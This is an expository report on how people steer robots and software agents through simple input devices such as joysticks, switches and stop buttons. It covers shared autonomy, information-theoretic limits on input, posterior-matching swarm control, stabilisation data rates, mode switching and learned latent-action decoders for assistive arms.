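# Steering an autonomous agent through a single input device

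## What does it mean to steer an autonomous agent through one input device?

A person can direct a capable machine or program through a much simpler control, such as a joystick, a switch, a stop button or a prompt that accepts only "approve" or "deny". Engineers have worked on this kind of control since the first remote-handling machines of the 1940s, and people now use it with wheelchair-mounted robot arms, surgical robots, spacecraft, partly automated cars and software agents. In nearly all of these, the control can express only a small part of what the machine can do at any moment, so either the person gives many inputs for each task or the machine does part of the task on its own.

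*Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that helps a person eat. The arm has seven joints, and the person controls it only with a two-axis joystick. To get the person a bite of tofu from the table, the arm must reach the tofu, cut off a piece and pick it up with a fork. Two axes cannot command all of those movements at once, so with a conventional arm the person has to switch the joystick between modes, four times for this one bite if every motion goes right.

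The person is the *operator*. The *agent* is the arm, together with the sensors and software that let it choose and carry out movements. The joystick is the *input device*, the only channel through which the operator acts on the agent. Losey and colleagues describe the task in the standard terms of sequential decision-making. The *state* at each moment includes the positions of the arm and the tofu. The agent takes an *action*, which here is a list of seven joint speeds, while the operator's input is two numbers. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. A *reward* represents what the operator wants by giving each state a score, which is high when there is tofu on the fork. Only the operator knows what earns a high score, so the agent has to rely on the joystick input.

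The arm moves, the state changes, and the operator sees where the fork is and pushes the joystick again. This is a *feedback loop*. Another loop runs inside the agent, from its sensors to its motors, and may repeat many times while the operator is still looking. Control engineers have their own terms for most of this. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) matches them to the ones above: the agent is a "controller", its policy is a "control law", and the surroundings it acts on are the "plant".

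Many people who need a seven-jointed robotic arm have at most two axes with which to control it. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) describes interviews and home visits in which most participants had only one or two degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement) for commanding an arm. The same people wanted time alone without a caregiver, were wary of fully autonomous robots because of how they might fail, and wanted to be in control of any robotic aid at all times. *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) points out that placing and orienting a gripper takes six numbers, while an ordinary wheelchair joystick supplies two. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), the input channels available to people with motor impairments are also noisy and tiring to use, which makes purely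 manual control of a complicated arm slow and often impractical.

### What the device can express

A joystick is one of the richer single input devices because it allows continuous steering. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) describes the common arrangement, in which a spring returns the stick to its centre and the commanded speed is proportional to how far the operator pushes it. Head movements can also provide continuous steering. A brain–computer interface or a sip-and-puff device, which reads the operator's breath through a tube, can do so too if the software can treat the signal as a continuous quantity.

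Other devices let the operator choose among options. In some automated feeding systems, the operator selects a food on a screen or by voice, and the robot fetches the bite without further instruction. The operator cannot choose the bite's size or timing. Losey and colleagues report that people with physical disabilities who answered a survey on assisted eating preferred a partly autonomous arm because it gave them more opportunity to convey their own preferences.

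A binary signal can take one of two values, such as on or off, or approve or deny. Raymond Goertz built manipulators for handling radioactive material from behind shielded walls. At first, the operator ran the motors with an array of on–off switches. These machines were slow and awkward, and Goertz later built arms with a mechanical link to the operator's hand.

The most limited input device is a stop button, which lets the operator end what the agent is doing but not indicate what it should do instead. An agent with a stop button carries on until the operator presses it, even if the operator has fallen asleep, whereas an agent waiting at an approval prompt does nothing until the operator answers.

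The same hardware can serve as different kinds of device. In the 1960s a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a controller that the operator wore on the shoulder. Moving it closed switches that signaled forward, stop or reverse for the different movements of a remote arm, and controls on the harness determined whether a closed switch produced steady motion or a single step. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, who described the controller in IEEE Spectrum (1967), also suggested combining words with gestures. The operator would enter the command "GET" and move the controller to show which object.

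### Who chooses the action

The effect of an input depends on who chooses the agent's action at each moment. This is clearest when the operator lets go of the joystick.

| Kind of control | Who chooses the action | With the joystick at rest |
|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | The operator | The arm stays still |
| Shared autonomy | Operator and agent jointly, in every action | The arm may keep moving on the agent's choice |
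| Traded control | Whichever of them has the turn | The arm stays still in the operator's turn and works on in the agent's |
| Supervisory control | The agent, within goals or corrections that the operator gives from time to time | The arm works on towards the last goal |

Niemeyer and colleagues put direct control at one end of a spectrum and supervisory control at the other, with shared control in between, and note that real systems often include parts of all three. Mars rovers are near the supervisory end because people on Earth set the goal of a movement and the rover uses its own sensors to get there. Engineers have proposed shared control for heart surgery, in which a robot would add the measured motion of the beating heart to the surgeon's commands so that the surgeon could work as if the patient were still.

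None of this has to depend on the input device. In *SAPS* (2026), fourteen participants controlled a Franka robot arm, in simulation and in reality, under several arrangements, without knowing which one was active. These included plain teleoperation, a blend of the operator's command with a pretrained model's output, and takeover, which is a form of traded control. In the simulated tasks, the software combined the two sources of commands twenty times a second, and the arrangements differed in the rule for combining them.

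Writers use "human in the loop" to mean different things, so the phrase adds little precision here. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, define it as "constant and uninterrupted physical control over the system", as when someone drives a car. For Hobbs and Li, it means that the agent takes no action without a human's approval, which suits decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. Their operator may never touch a control except to approve an action. Firlej and Taeihagh come close to this approval sense themselves when they discuss weapons, applying the phrase to machines that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command.

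From here on, "human in the loop" means that the agent acts only after the operator approves. Constant physical control is called direct teleoperation. "Human on the loop" causes less disagreement, and both pairs of authors use it for an operator who oversees an agent that acts by itself. Hobbs and Li stress the guidance the operator gives along the way, while Firlej and Taeihagh stress the power to override, the "finger on the button".

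### From remote handling to shared autonomy

The term "supervisory control" is older than "shared control". Ferrell and Sheridan introduced it in 1967, chiefly for places such as the Moon, where signal delay would make guiding every movement from Earth slow. A computer at the remote site would control the manipulator and make simple, routine decisions. The operator would occasionally set a sequence of subgoals, adjust the device's parameters and compensate for its limited ability to make decisions. Ferrell and Sheridan also had in mind operators with a disability or with other tasks to do. A historical account from the National Academies adds that, even without signal delay, a machine that reacts on the spot can avoid a collision or keep hold of a slipping object faster than a distant person can.

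Early experiments in handing work over to the machine had mixed results. S. G. McCandlish, one of the MIT group, simulated a manipulator on a computer screen and had practised operators move a block from one hole to another with as few commands as possible. They steered with knobs and switches, and could also call automatic routines for parts of the job, such as centring the block over the hole. The routines eventually reduced the number of commands, but not at first. When a routine was not completely reliable, operators often called up the display to reassure themselves that the system was still working.

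Shared control appeared in the early 1970s, during work on an autonomous control system at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose historical section Sheridan reviewed. Early shared-control systems inferred the operator's task from their inputs and adjusted the machine's action to fit. At the time, engineers classed both shared and traded control as types of supervisory control. Niemeyer and colleagues instead treat shared control as a separate category, so older and newer texts can disagree about what "supervisory" includes.

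The term "shared autonomy" followed nearly twenty years later. One of its first uses was for ROTEX, a German experiment that put a remotely controlled robot aboard the Space Shuttle *Columbia* in 1993. A signal took six to seven seconds to go up and back, so the robot used feedback from its own sensors to control fine work, such as turning a shaft. People on the ground assigned the tasks.

Early writers treated "shared control" and "shared autonomy" as the same thing. *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues, 2021) tried to separate them, using "shared control" when a person adjusts how much autonomy the robot has and "shared autonomy" when the robot adjusts it automatically. The distinction is real, but usage has not followed it. Hagenow and colleagues, who include Selvaggio, went back to using the terms interchangeably, as this report does.

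### What researchers build now

Hagenow and colleagues searched three prominent robotics venues for papers from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned either term. They found 405 and kept the 195 that implemented such a system. Direct control interfaces such as joysticks, gamepads and keyboards were the most common input method, used in 54 papers. Haptic devices, which let the operator feel forces, came next with 44. Another 23 papers used physiological signals such as muscle activity, and only 4 used language, all from 2023 or 2024. The most common application was assistive robotics, with 49 papers. The search required the word "robot" and left out several large robotics venues as well as specialised ones for fields like surgery, so the counts describe general robotics research and do not apply to software agents.

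The 195 papers provide less evidence about operators than their number suggests. Forty-one had fewer than two participants, which typically means that the researchers ran no user study or only demonstrated the system themselves. Among studies with more than two participants, the median was 10, and most experiments took less than an hour. A single session with ten people can show that a method works and roughly how it feels to use, but it can show little about rare failures or habits that form over months. Hagenow and colleagues give the example of an owner who might settle for coffee more often because their robot makes coffee well and tea badly.

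In some of the newest systems, the joystick directs a robot that runs a general-purpose model. In *Assistron* (2026), operators used a joystick and their voice to direct a robot that ran a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and verbal instructions into movements. The task took 324.5 seconds, slightly longer than the 305.9 seconds with a plain joystick. Operators gave input for 56.5 percent of that time, or about 183 seconds, and the robot worked by itself for the rest. If the plain joystick needed input throughout, operators spent some 40 percent less time giving input with *Assistron*.

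The operator keeps *formal control*, the right and the technical ability to give an input. *Effective control*, how much the input changes what happens, can still be limited in three main ways. The input may be coarse, since two numbers do not describe a seven-joint cutting motion and "deny" does not indicate what would have been acceptable. It may be late, because the signal takes seconds to arrive or because the operator notices a problem only after the agent has acted. Or it may change only part of what the agent does, as when a surgeon guides the instrument and the robot's software alone determines how it follows the heartbeat.

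## How much can one simple input tell the agent?

Information theory measures an input by how much uncertainty it removes. The unit is the *bit*, the amount that a yes-or-no answer conveys when both answers were equally likely. Two such answers can pick out one of four possibilities, and three can pick out one of eight. It takes log₂ N bits to pick out one of N equally likely possibilities. A two-position switch can therefore convey at most one bit each time the operator uses it, and a choice from a menu of sixty items can convey at most 5.9 bits.

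A predictable input conveys less information. Suppose a software agent asks for approval before every step, and its operator approves 95 times out of 100. A denial then conveys 4.3 bits, an approval conveys only 0.07, and the average reply conveys about 0.29. If the operator approves 99 times out of 100, the average falls to 0.08 bits.

Errors reduce the amount further. People press the wrong button, and a device that reads breath or brain activity sometimes misreads it. The simplest model of this is the *binary symmetric channel*, which accepts one of two inputs and, with a fixed probability p, delivers the other one instead. Its *capacity*, the greatest rate at which information can pass through it reliably, is

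C = 1 − h(p) bits per input, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The function h is the *binary entropy*, which here measures how uncertain the agent remains about whether the channel flipped a given input. With no errors, h is 0 and each input carries a full bit. An error rate of 10 percent removes almost half of that, leaving 0.53 bits. At 50 percent, the inputs are no better than coin tosses and the capacity is zero. Above 50 percent, the capacity rises again, because a switch that always delivers the wrong signal is as useful as a perfect one if the agent knows about the fault. Some researchers also use capacity to measure how much influence someone has over what happens.

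### Searching with "before" and "after"

A fraction of a bit is very little with which to direct a complicated machine, so the agent has to make good use of each input. Canal, Diaz-Mercado and colleagues (2022), in *A Low-complexity Brain-computer Interface for High-complexity Robot Swarm Control*, let an operator arrange ten small wheeled robots into a formation using only a two-valued signal. Their method was a version of *posterior matching*, a scheme for communicating over a noisy channel when the sender can see what the receiver has understood so far. *Optimal Feedback Communication via Posterior Matching* (2009) sets out the general theory. Applied to an operator and an agent, it works like this:

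1. The designer puts every behaviour the agent can carry out into one fixed order, like words in a dictionary, and the software gives each the same starting probability.
2. The agent performs the median behaviour, the one that divides the total probability in half.
3. The operator replies "before" if the behaviour they want comes earlier in the order, and "after" if it comes later.
4. The software multiplies the probability of every behaviour on the indicated side by 1 − p and that of every other behaviour by p, then rescales them so that they add up to one.
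5. The agent performs the new median behaviour, and the exchange repeats until one behaviour's probability passes a threshold that the designer chose in advance.

The swarm's dictionary contained 60 formations, each a regular polygon with one of five horizontal positions, one of two vertical positions, three, four or five sides, and one of two sizes. The first property in which two formations differed decided which came first, as the first differing letter does for words. A formation further to the left came before one further to the right, whatever their shapes. If two were in the same place, the one with fewer sides came first.

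Under these rules the swarm starts with the thirty-first formation, a small triangle halfway across the arena in the upper of the two positions. Thirty formations come before it, and the reply "after" covers the other thirty, including the triangle itself. With an error rate of 21.8 percent, a reply of "before" raises the probability of each earlier formation from 1.67 to 2.61 percent and lowers that of each other formation to 0.73 percent. The next median is around the twentieth formation, rather than about the fifteenth as in an ordinary search by halving, because the later formations keep some probability in case the reply was wrong.

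That caution matters because a search that discards half of the dictionary at each reply needs about six correct replies in a row, and at this error rate the chance of getting them is about 23 percent. A single mistake permanently discards the wanted formation. Posterior matching can recover from a mistake because later replies can raise the probability that the wrong reply lowered.

The operator only has to compare the formation in front of them with the one they have in mind, without thinking about probabilities. Each reply can change the position, shape and size of the next guess simultaneously, so the operator doesn't have to adjust these properties one at a time.

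### The swarm experiments

Canal and colleagues first checked whether people could make these comparisons. They recruited 150 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had each of them sort pairs of shapes by clicking "before" or "after". Mean accuracy over the 144 scored pairs was 95.8 percent, and the median participant got 99.3 percent right. People did as well when the shapes differed only in size, the last property in the order, as when they differed in horizontal position. These were experienced workers who had a summary of the rules on screen and could earn a bonus for scoring at least 95 percent, so the result shows how accurate people can be when they are careful and can see the rules.

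A pilot test then tried the whole system with one operator, the paper's first author. Electrodes on his scalp recorded brain activity while he imagined bending his left wrist for "before" or his right wrist for "after", and he used these signals to steer a simulated swarm through 70 trials over seven days. Although 21.8 percent of the inputs were wrong, the swarm settled on exactly the right formation in 75.7 percent of trials, compared with the 1.67 percent expected from random choice. He also completed two successful trials with physical robots.

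Canal and colleagues put the operator's sorting mistakes at about 4.2 percent, the error rate in the online study. They attributed most of the remaining errors to a brain signal that became harder to classify as a trial went on, possibly because of fatigue. The error rate approached 50 percent in long trials. They excluded an eighth day, which the operator abandoned after three trials because he felt he had completely lost the ability to give inputs. The error rate that day was 53 percent, at which an input conveys almost no information. The 75.7 percent figure therefore describes one well-informed person on days when the device worked.

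Choosing one of 60 formations takes 5.9 bits. At an error rate of 21.8 percent, the capacity is about 0.24 bits per input, so the operator should need about 24 inputs. This is only a rough estimate, because capacity is the rate achievable over long messages, where good and bad luck average out, and a choice among 60 options is a very short message. In the pilot, 49 of the 70 trials ended within 18 inputs.

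Part of the difference comes from the swarm's mistakes. A trial that may end on the wrong formation conveys less than 5.9 bits on average. The standard formula for the information in such a choice, where P is the probability of a correct result, is

log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)].

With 60 options and 75.7 percent accuracy, the formula gives about 3.7 bits per trial. At 0.24 bits per input, a trial would need about 15 inputs, and the median trial ended somewhere between 13 and 18. This agreement is closer than we should expect from such a rough calculation, since the formula treats every wrong formation as equally likely and the error rate changed during each trial.

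The same arithmetic shows how the number of inputs grows with the number of options.

| Error rate | Bits per input | Inputs for 60 options | Inputs for 6,561 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 6 | 13 |
| 4.2% | 0.75 | 8 | 17 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 11 | 24 |
| 21.8% | 0.24 | 24 | 52 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 50 | 107 |

The 4.2 percent row assumes that the device never misreads a signal, so the only errors are the operator's sorting mistakes. The 30 percent row uses the highest error rate that Canal and colleagues accepted from their signal classifier in training. Choosing among 6,561 behaviours, the largest dictionary in their main simulations, takes about as many inputs at 10 percent error as choosing among 60 formations takes at 21.8 percent. Cutting the error rate by about half therefore lets the operator choose among roughly a hundred times as many options with about the same number of inputs.

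How the agent uses the inputs matters even more. Canal and colleagues also simulated a *stepwise search*, in which each reply moves the guess one place along the dictionary. Even if every input is correct, a search that starts in the middle needs an average of 15 steps to reach the wanted formation among 60 options, and about 1,640 among 6,561. In the simulations, posterior matching did far better on every measure.

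The operator can choose only formations that the designers put in the dictionary, and must already know which one they want. The 5.9 bits specify only the formation, and software on the robots uses the positions of their neighbours to work out where each one should go. Instead of asking questions, other agents reweight possible goals according to how the operator moves a joystick.

### How fast people can make choices

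The swarm operator's inputs were slow as well as unreliable. Each took about ten seconds for a pause, a countdown and a five-second recording, and then the robots had to move. Even excluding the time the robots took to move, the rate was about 0.024 bits per second. A faster device could improve on that. The system in *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* identifies, every four seconds, which of ten visual targets the user has selected, or at most 0.83 bits per second.

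At some point, the person limits how much information the agent can receive. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed measurements from most of the past century and put human throughput at about 10 bits per second. They count only differences that matter to the task, so when a typist copies text, how hard they strike each key doesn't count. An expert typing 120 words per minute makes ten keystrokes per second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable, so the typist's rate is 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that this corresponds to about 1,000 different strings of letters the typist could produce in the next second.

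Video games give similar results, with 10 bits per second for a professional *StarCraft* player and about 7 for expert *Tetris* players. Laboratory tests of fast, accurate movement give 10 to 12. In choice-reaction experiments, a person sees one of several signals and makes the matching response as quickly as possible. These experiments may be the closest to an operator's work at a control panel, and they give only about 5 bits per second.

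Zheng and Meister tested whether the hands are the bottleneck by looking at blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record-holder needed 5.5 seconds to study it, so he took in about 12 bits per second while his hands had little to do.

The estimates vary more than the headline figure of about 10 bits per second suggests. Zheng and Meister calculate about 13 bits per second for spoken English at a comfortable pace, but their table also lists 39 for speech across 17 languages. The result depends heavily on how much of a message the analyst treats as predictable, so "about 10" is best read as an order of magnitude.

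Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He said including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. The objection carries less weight for a single input device, because the reflexes that keep a person upright do not pass through a joystick. It could matter for a device that reads whole-body movement.

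Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that all the existing measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies and fixed tasks, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain that a better interface might reach. Jiang still expects diminishing returns, because more electrodes can make a signal clearer and cut errors, but a person still has to form, select and confirm an intention. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist whom Zheng and Meister thank in their acknowledgments, told Scientific American that neural engineering might never get past the limit.

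### How much instability a slow channel can handle

An operator can take time to choose a formation, but other tasks get worse during a delay, as when a vehicle veers further off course the longer nobody corrects it. In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, Nair, Evans and colleagues study the lowest feedback rate, in bits per unit of time, that can stabilise such a system. The *data-rate theorem* gives this minimum for linear systems, in which a deviation grows in proportion to its size. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), Nair and Evans proved a version for systems with random disturbances, and Tatikonda and Mitter proved one of the more general versions for systems without random disturbances.

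In the simplest case, one number x measures how far the system is from where it should be:

xₙ₊₁ = a xₙ + zₙ − uₙ.

At each step, the deviation x grows by a factor a, a random disturbance z shifts it, and the agent subtracts a correction u. An agent that learns about x only through a channel carrying R bits per step can keep x bounded only if R is greater than log₂ a. When several quantities grow at once, R must be greater than the sum of the base-2 logarithms of their growth factors (Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, 2003, *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*).

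Suppose the agent receives one bit per step and knows that the deviation lies within a certain range. During each step, that range stretches by the factor a. The bit can tell the agent which half of the range contains the deviation, which halves the range. If a is less than 2, the range shrinks overall. If a is greater than 2, the agent's uncertainty grows at every step, however it uses the bit.

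*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that one bit per step is enough whenever *a* is below 2, even if the disturbances have no maximum size. If their maximum size is B, the scheme keeps the deviation within B/(1 − *a*/2) in the long run. That limit is 4B when *a* is 1.5 but 20B when *a* is 1.9, so a system with *a* just below 2 can be mathematically stable and still swing too widely to be useful.

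Disturbances without a maximum size need a more elaborate scheme, because one will eventually push the system outside the range the agent expects. In Kostina and colleagues' scheme, most bits indicate which side of the target the system is on, but at scheduled moments a bit instead indicates whether the deviation is still within the expected range. If it is not, the agent stops correcting and widens the range exponentially until it contains the deviation again. A computer can easily keep track of a signal whose meaning changes on a schedule, but a person using a switch would probably find it hard.

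Suppose the operator can send one error-free bit every four seconds. The operator can then control the deviation only if it grows by less than a factor of two in that time, which means a growth rate below (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17 per second. When a weight is balanced on top of a light one-metre rod, its deviation from the vertical grows at a rate of about 3.1 per second. Keeping it upright takes at least 4.5 bits per second, eighteen times what this operator can send. The agent therefore has to balance the rod using its own sensors, which can supply information much faster, while the operator decides where the rod should go.

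The theorem gives the fastest growth in the deviation that each of the earlier rates could counter if the agent learned about the deviation only from the operator.

| Channel | Bits per second | Deviation must take longer than this to double |
|---|---|---|
| Expert typing | 10 | 0.1 s |
| Choice-reaction tasks | 5 | 0.2 s |
| Visual interface, ten targets | 0.83 | 1.2 s |
| One error-free bit every four seconds | 0.25 | 4 s |
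| Brain signals in the swarm pilot | 0.024 | 41 s |

These are best cases, which assume that the operator sees the deviation exactly, encodes it perfectly and reacts without delay. The last row is especially optimistic, because ordinary capacity is not enough when the channel makes errors. The effect of an early mistake grows with the system until the agent corrects it, so the agent's estimate of each old input has to become steadily more reliable. Sahai and Mitter defined a stricter quantity for this purpose, anytime capacity, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*. The rate also varies if the operator sometimes looks away. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009) worked out the conditions for stability over such channels in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*.

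### Does the operator need as many responses as the world has disturbances?

Decades earlier, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had proposed a much broader limit, the *law of requisite variety*. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) uses "variety" to mean the number of different states or moves available to something. The law applies to a regulator that responds to disturbances to keep an outcome steady. Suppose there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, and that, for any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then the regulator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. For example, with 60 disturbances and two responses, at least 30 outcomes remain possible.

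Whether the law limits what a person can control with a two-way switch depends on who does the regulating, though some people interested in AI safety have read it as a fundamental limit on human control over more capable systems. A household thermostat might have a dial with twenty settings, while the weather, the open windows and the number of people in the room can vary in countless ways. The thermostat needs the variety because it responds to these changes, by switching the heating on and off. The person setting the dial needs only enough settings to distinguish the temperatures they might want.

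Skilled human movement has a similar structure. Jiang describes someone solving a Rubik's cube, who decides only a few times per second which face to turn. Each turn involves grip, finger position, muscle coordination and constant correction by touch, but trained movement patterns and reflexes handle these without a new decision. In the swarm, too, the operator chose one of 60 formations and the robots dealt with one another's positions. Under Ashby's law, therefore, an operator who sets only the goal must be able to distinguish it from the alternatives, and the agent must have enough variety to reach it, but the operator does not have to match the variety of the world.

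The law applies to the operator again when the agent pursues the wrong goal, because the agent's own actions are then the disturbances that the operator has to counter through the input device. An operator with two possible replies cannot correct sixty different mistakes in sixty different ways.

A stop button can still be effective in that situation because it breaks one of the law's assumptions. If the agent is an arm standing over a table, pressing the button makes it stand still, and the outcome is much the same whatever mistake it was about to make, so a single response deals with many disturbances. In a car on a motorway, the outcome of stopping depends on the lane, the traffic behind and the speed, so the same button removes much less of the danger.

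## How does the agent work out what an input means?

A push to the right on a two-axis joystick sends the same pair of numbers whether the operator wants to move a fork sideways, tilt it or start cutting, so the agent needs a rule for turning those numbers into an action. Either the operator selects the rule, usually with a button, or the agent works out the meaning from the situation and earlier inputs.

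### Switching modes

The standard way to control a wheelchair-mounted arm is *mode switching*. Kinova's JACO arm has six joints and a gripper, and its joystick tilts along two axes and twists around a third. In one mode the joystick moves the hand through space, in another it turns the wrist, and in a third it opens and closes the fingers. The operator changes modes with buttons, and a pattern of four lights shows the current mode.

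*Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2016) reports interviews with three people who used a Kinova robot arm at home every day. All three had trouble changing modes. Eating took so many movements that they often gave up and relied on their caregivers, and they had to concentrate to remember which mode the arm was in. Kinova employees told the researchers that forgetting the mode could be "a real nightmare".

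To measure how much time people spend changing modes, Herlant and colleagues asked six able-bodied people to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar with a similar arm. Mode changes took up 17.4 percent of participants' time, counting the pauses before and after each button press. Each change took about one to three seconds, depending on the modes involved. Over roughly half an hour, participants switched more than 100 times on average and did not get significantly faster.

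Mode switching also causes failures. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025), twelve power wheelchair users tried to open a cabinet with a robotic arm, which they controlled through a joystick with four modes. They succeeded in only 39 percent of attempts. The robot's hand has to turn as it follows the arc of the door, but turning and moving were in different modes. Several participants avoided the wrist mode and only pulled, and the door often bounced back.

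The same people also tried a system that needed no guesswork. They moved a camera on the arm's wrist towards a printed tag on the cabinet, tapped a circle on a touchscreen, and the arm did the rest. This worked more than 90 percent of the time. In the task that included the cabinet, median workload fell from 40.4 to 22.5 on a 100-point scale. Even so, only six participants preferred this system, five preferred the joystick, and one liked both. Those who chose the joystick mentioned its flexibility and a greater sense of control.

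Some of the difficulty comes from badly chosen modes. In a conventional wrist mode, the same push can turn the gripper in a different direction after the gripper has rotated 90 degrees. In *Point and Go*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed a mode in which the operator points the gripper sideways with one axis and drives it in that direction with another, so the gripper can turn and move without a mode switch. Eleven non-disabled participants used it to move a banana, pour cereal and open a cabinet. The average time fell from 111.9 seconds with conventional modes to 76.8, and the number of mode switches fell from 11.1 to 7.4.

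Software can also change the mode for the operator. Herlant and colleagues had 15 people steer a simulated robot across a flat map, with one mode for vertical movement and one for horizontal. When each switch took a second or two, some people chose a longer route to avoid switching. Otherwise, they were usually in whichever mode would get them to the destination fastest, so the researchers programmed the robot to switch into that mode automatically. Participants in a further experiment reported that the robot switched when and where they would have. *In Time and Space*, a 2023 study, found a similar benefit on a robot arm, where two adaptive control methods reduced the average number of switches from 19.6 with conventional modes to fewer than 10.

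The simulated robot had a known destination, but a robot arm in someone's kitchen usually does not. *Incrementally Learned Shared Autonomy and Intelligent Mode Switching for Assistive Teleoperation* describes a newer system, LAMS, that uses a large language model to predict the right mode from a description of the task and learns from the operator's corrections.

### Learning what the joystick should do

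Losey and colleagues, whose tofu example opened this report, removed the modes altogether. Their method uses *latent actions*, a small set of numbers that stands for the arm's full movement. A caregiver first guides the arm by hand through tasks such as reaching, cutting and scooping, while the software records each situation and the action that went with it. The software then trains a neural network in two halves. The *encoder* compresses each seven-number action into two numbers, and the *decoder* tries to reconstruct the action from those two numbers and the situation. After training, the joystick takes the encoder's place:

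a_h = φ(z, c)

Here z is the joystick input, c is the *context* (what the agent knows about the situation), and φ is the decoder. The output, a_h, is a full action of seven joint speeds.

Losey and colleagues list four properties that make a decoder usable:

- *Conditioning:* the decoder takes the context into account, so the same push can have different effects in different situations.
- *Controllability:* some sequence of inputs can take the arm from any state in the demonstrations to any other.
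- *Consistency:* the same input has similar effects in nearby states. If the operator holds the joystick to the right, the arm should not go right for a while and then turn back.
- *Scalability:* a larger push produces a larger movement.

Training encourages these properties by minimising

‖a − φ(z, c)‖² + λ · KL.

The first term is the squared difference between the demonstrated action a and the decoder's reconstruction. The second penalises encoder outputs that stray from a standard bell-shaped distribution, which discourages sudden jumps in what the joystick means. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty.

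Conditioning on context made the largest difference in simulation, where a five-jointed arm learned to trace a wave under the control of a single number. Neural networks that used the context reconstructed the movements with less than 4 percent of the error of a simple linear method, while networks that ignored it did about as badly as the linear method.

For the eating task, the context has to include the agent's estimate of the goal as well as the position of the arm. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) introduced this approach. At the start of a meal, the agent has not yet identified which food the operator wants, so a push to the left or right moves the arm towards one food or another. When the arm is over the tofu and the agent's estimate of the goal is fairly certain, the same push changes the angle of the fork for cutting. The agent adds some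 movement of its own to keep the fork from drifting away.

Ten Stanford students tested the method on two eating tasks. In the first, they cut a slice of tofu and moved it to a plate. In the second, they stabbed a marshmallow, scooped it through icing and dipped it in rice. Each participant did both tasks under four conditions: they controlled the fork's movement either directly or through the learned decoder, each with and without automatic help towards the likely goal. The decoder had learned from 20 minutes of demonstrations.

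Automatic help kept the fork significantly closer to the plates with either kind of control. The decoder helped with the fork's angle. In the marshmallow task, participants with direct control and automatic help kept the fork in its stabbing position throughout, while those with the decoder and the same help turned it to scoop. Participants using the decoder and automatic help together had the shortest total time and went the least time without touching the joystick.

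Losey and colleagues also tested the decoder without automatic help. Ten people steered a fork to a chosen marshmallow and succeeded in 44 of 50 trials, a higher rate than in an existing dataset of 24 people who used modes and various levels of assistance. No one tried both, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Stronger evidence comes from a study in which the same eleven people used both the decoder and direct control to make a mock apple pie. They were faster and moved the joystick less with the decoder, although they did not clearly prefer it.

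Two men with disabilities, both experienced users of robot arms, then controlled the robot from home over a video link, using the decoder with automatic help. The marshmallow task took each of them more than five minutes with a version of their usual controls and less than two minutes with the new method. One said he was not sure at first what the joystick directions meant, but found them intuitive after a minute or two.

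People disagree about what a joystick push should do. One person expects a push down to cut the tofu, while another expects it to stab. Losey and colleagues therefore showed operators a few example movements, asked which push should produce each one, and trained a second network to translate the operator's pushes into the ones the decoder expected. Ten answers were too few to train this network well, so the researchers added three assumptions: a push twice as large should move the arm twice as far, the opposite push should undo a movement, and the same push should have a similar effect in nearby positions. With these assumptions, ten simulated answers worked almost as well as a thousand. In a study with ten volunteers, some got stuck when using a network trained without the assumptions because no push moved the arm the way they wanted.

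A learned decoder can still be harder to use than ordinary modes. Wang and colleagues also tested a different learned mapping, which averaged 126.8 seconds, longer than either set of modes. It did about as well as the redesigned modes on the banana task but was 123 seconds slower at opening the cabinet. The learned mapping reduced the arm's movements to two dimensions, while the redesigned modes used all three axes of the joystick, so the comparison partly reflects the extra axis.

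The decoder is also of little use for a task it wasn't trained on. Losey and colleagues suggest that the operator go back to modes for a new task, and that the software add the recording to its training data. They note that retraining might interfere with movements the decoder had already learned.

### Inferring the goal

The agent in the eating task estimates the operator's goal by *Bayesian inference*, the same kind of calculation that the robot swarm made after each "before" or "after". It multiplies the probability of each goal on its list by how likely the latest input would be if the operator had that goal, then rescales the results:

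b_new(g) ∝ P(u | s, g) · b_old(g)

Here b(g) is the probability of goal g, u is the input, and s is the state.

To use the formula, the agent needs a model of how people steer. The usual one treats the operator as *noisily rational*, meaning that better inputs are more likely but mistakes happen:

P(u | s, g) ∝ exp(−β · cost of u for goal g)

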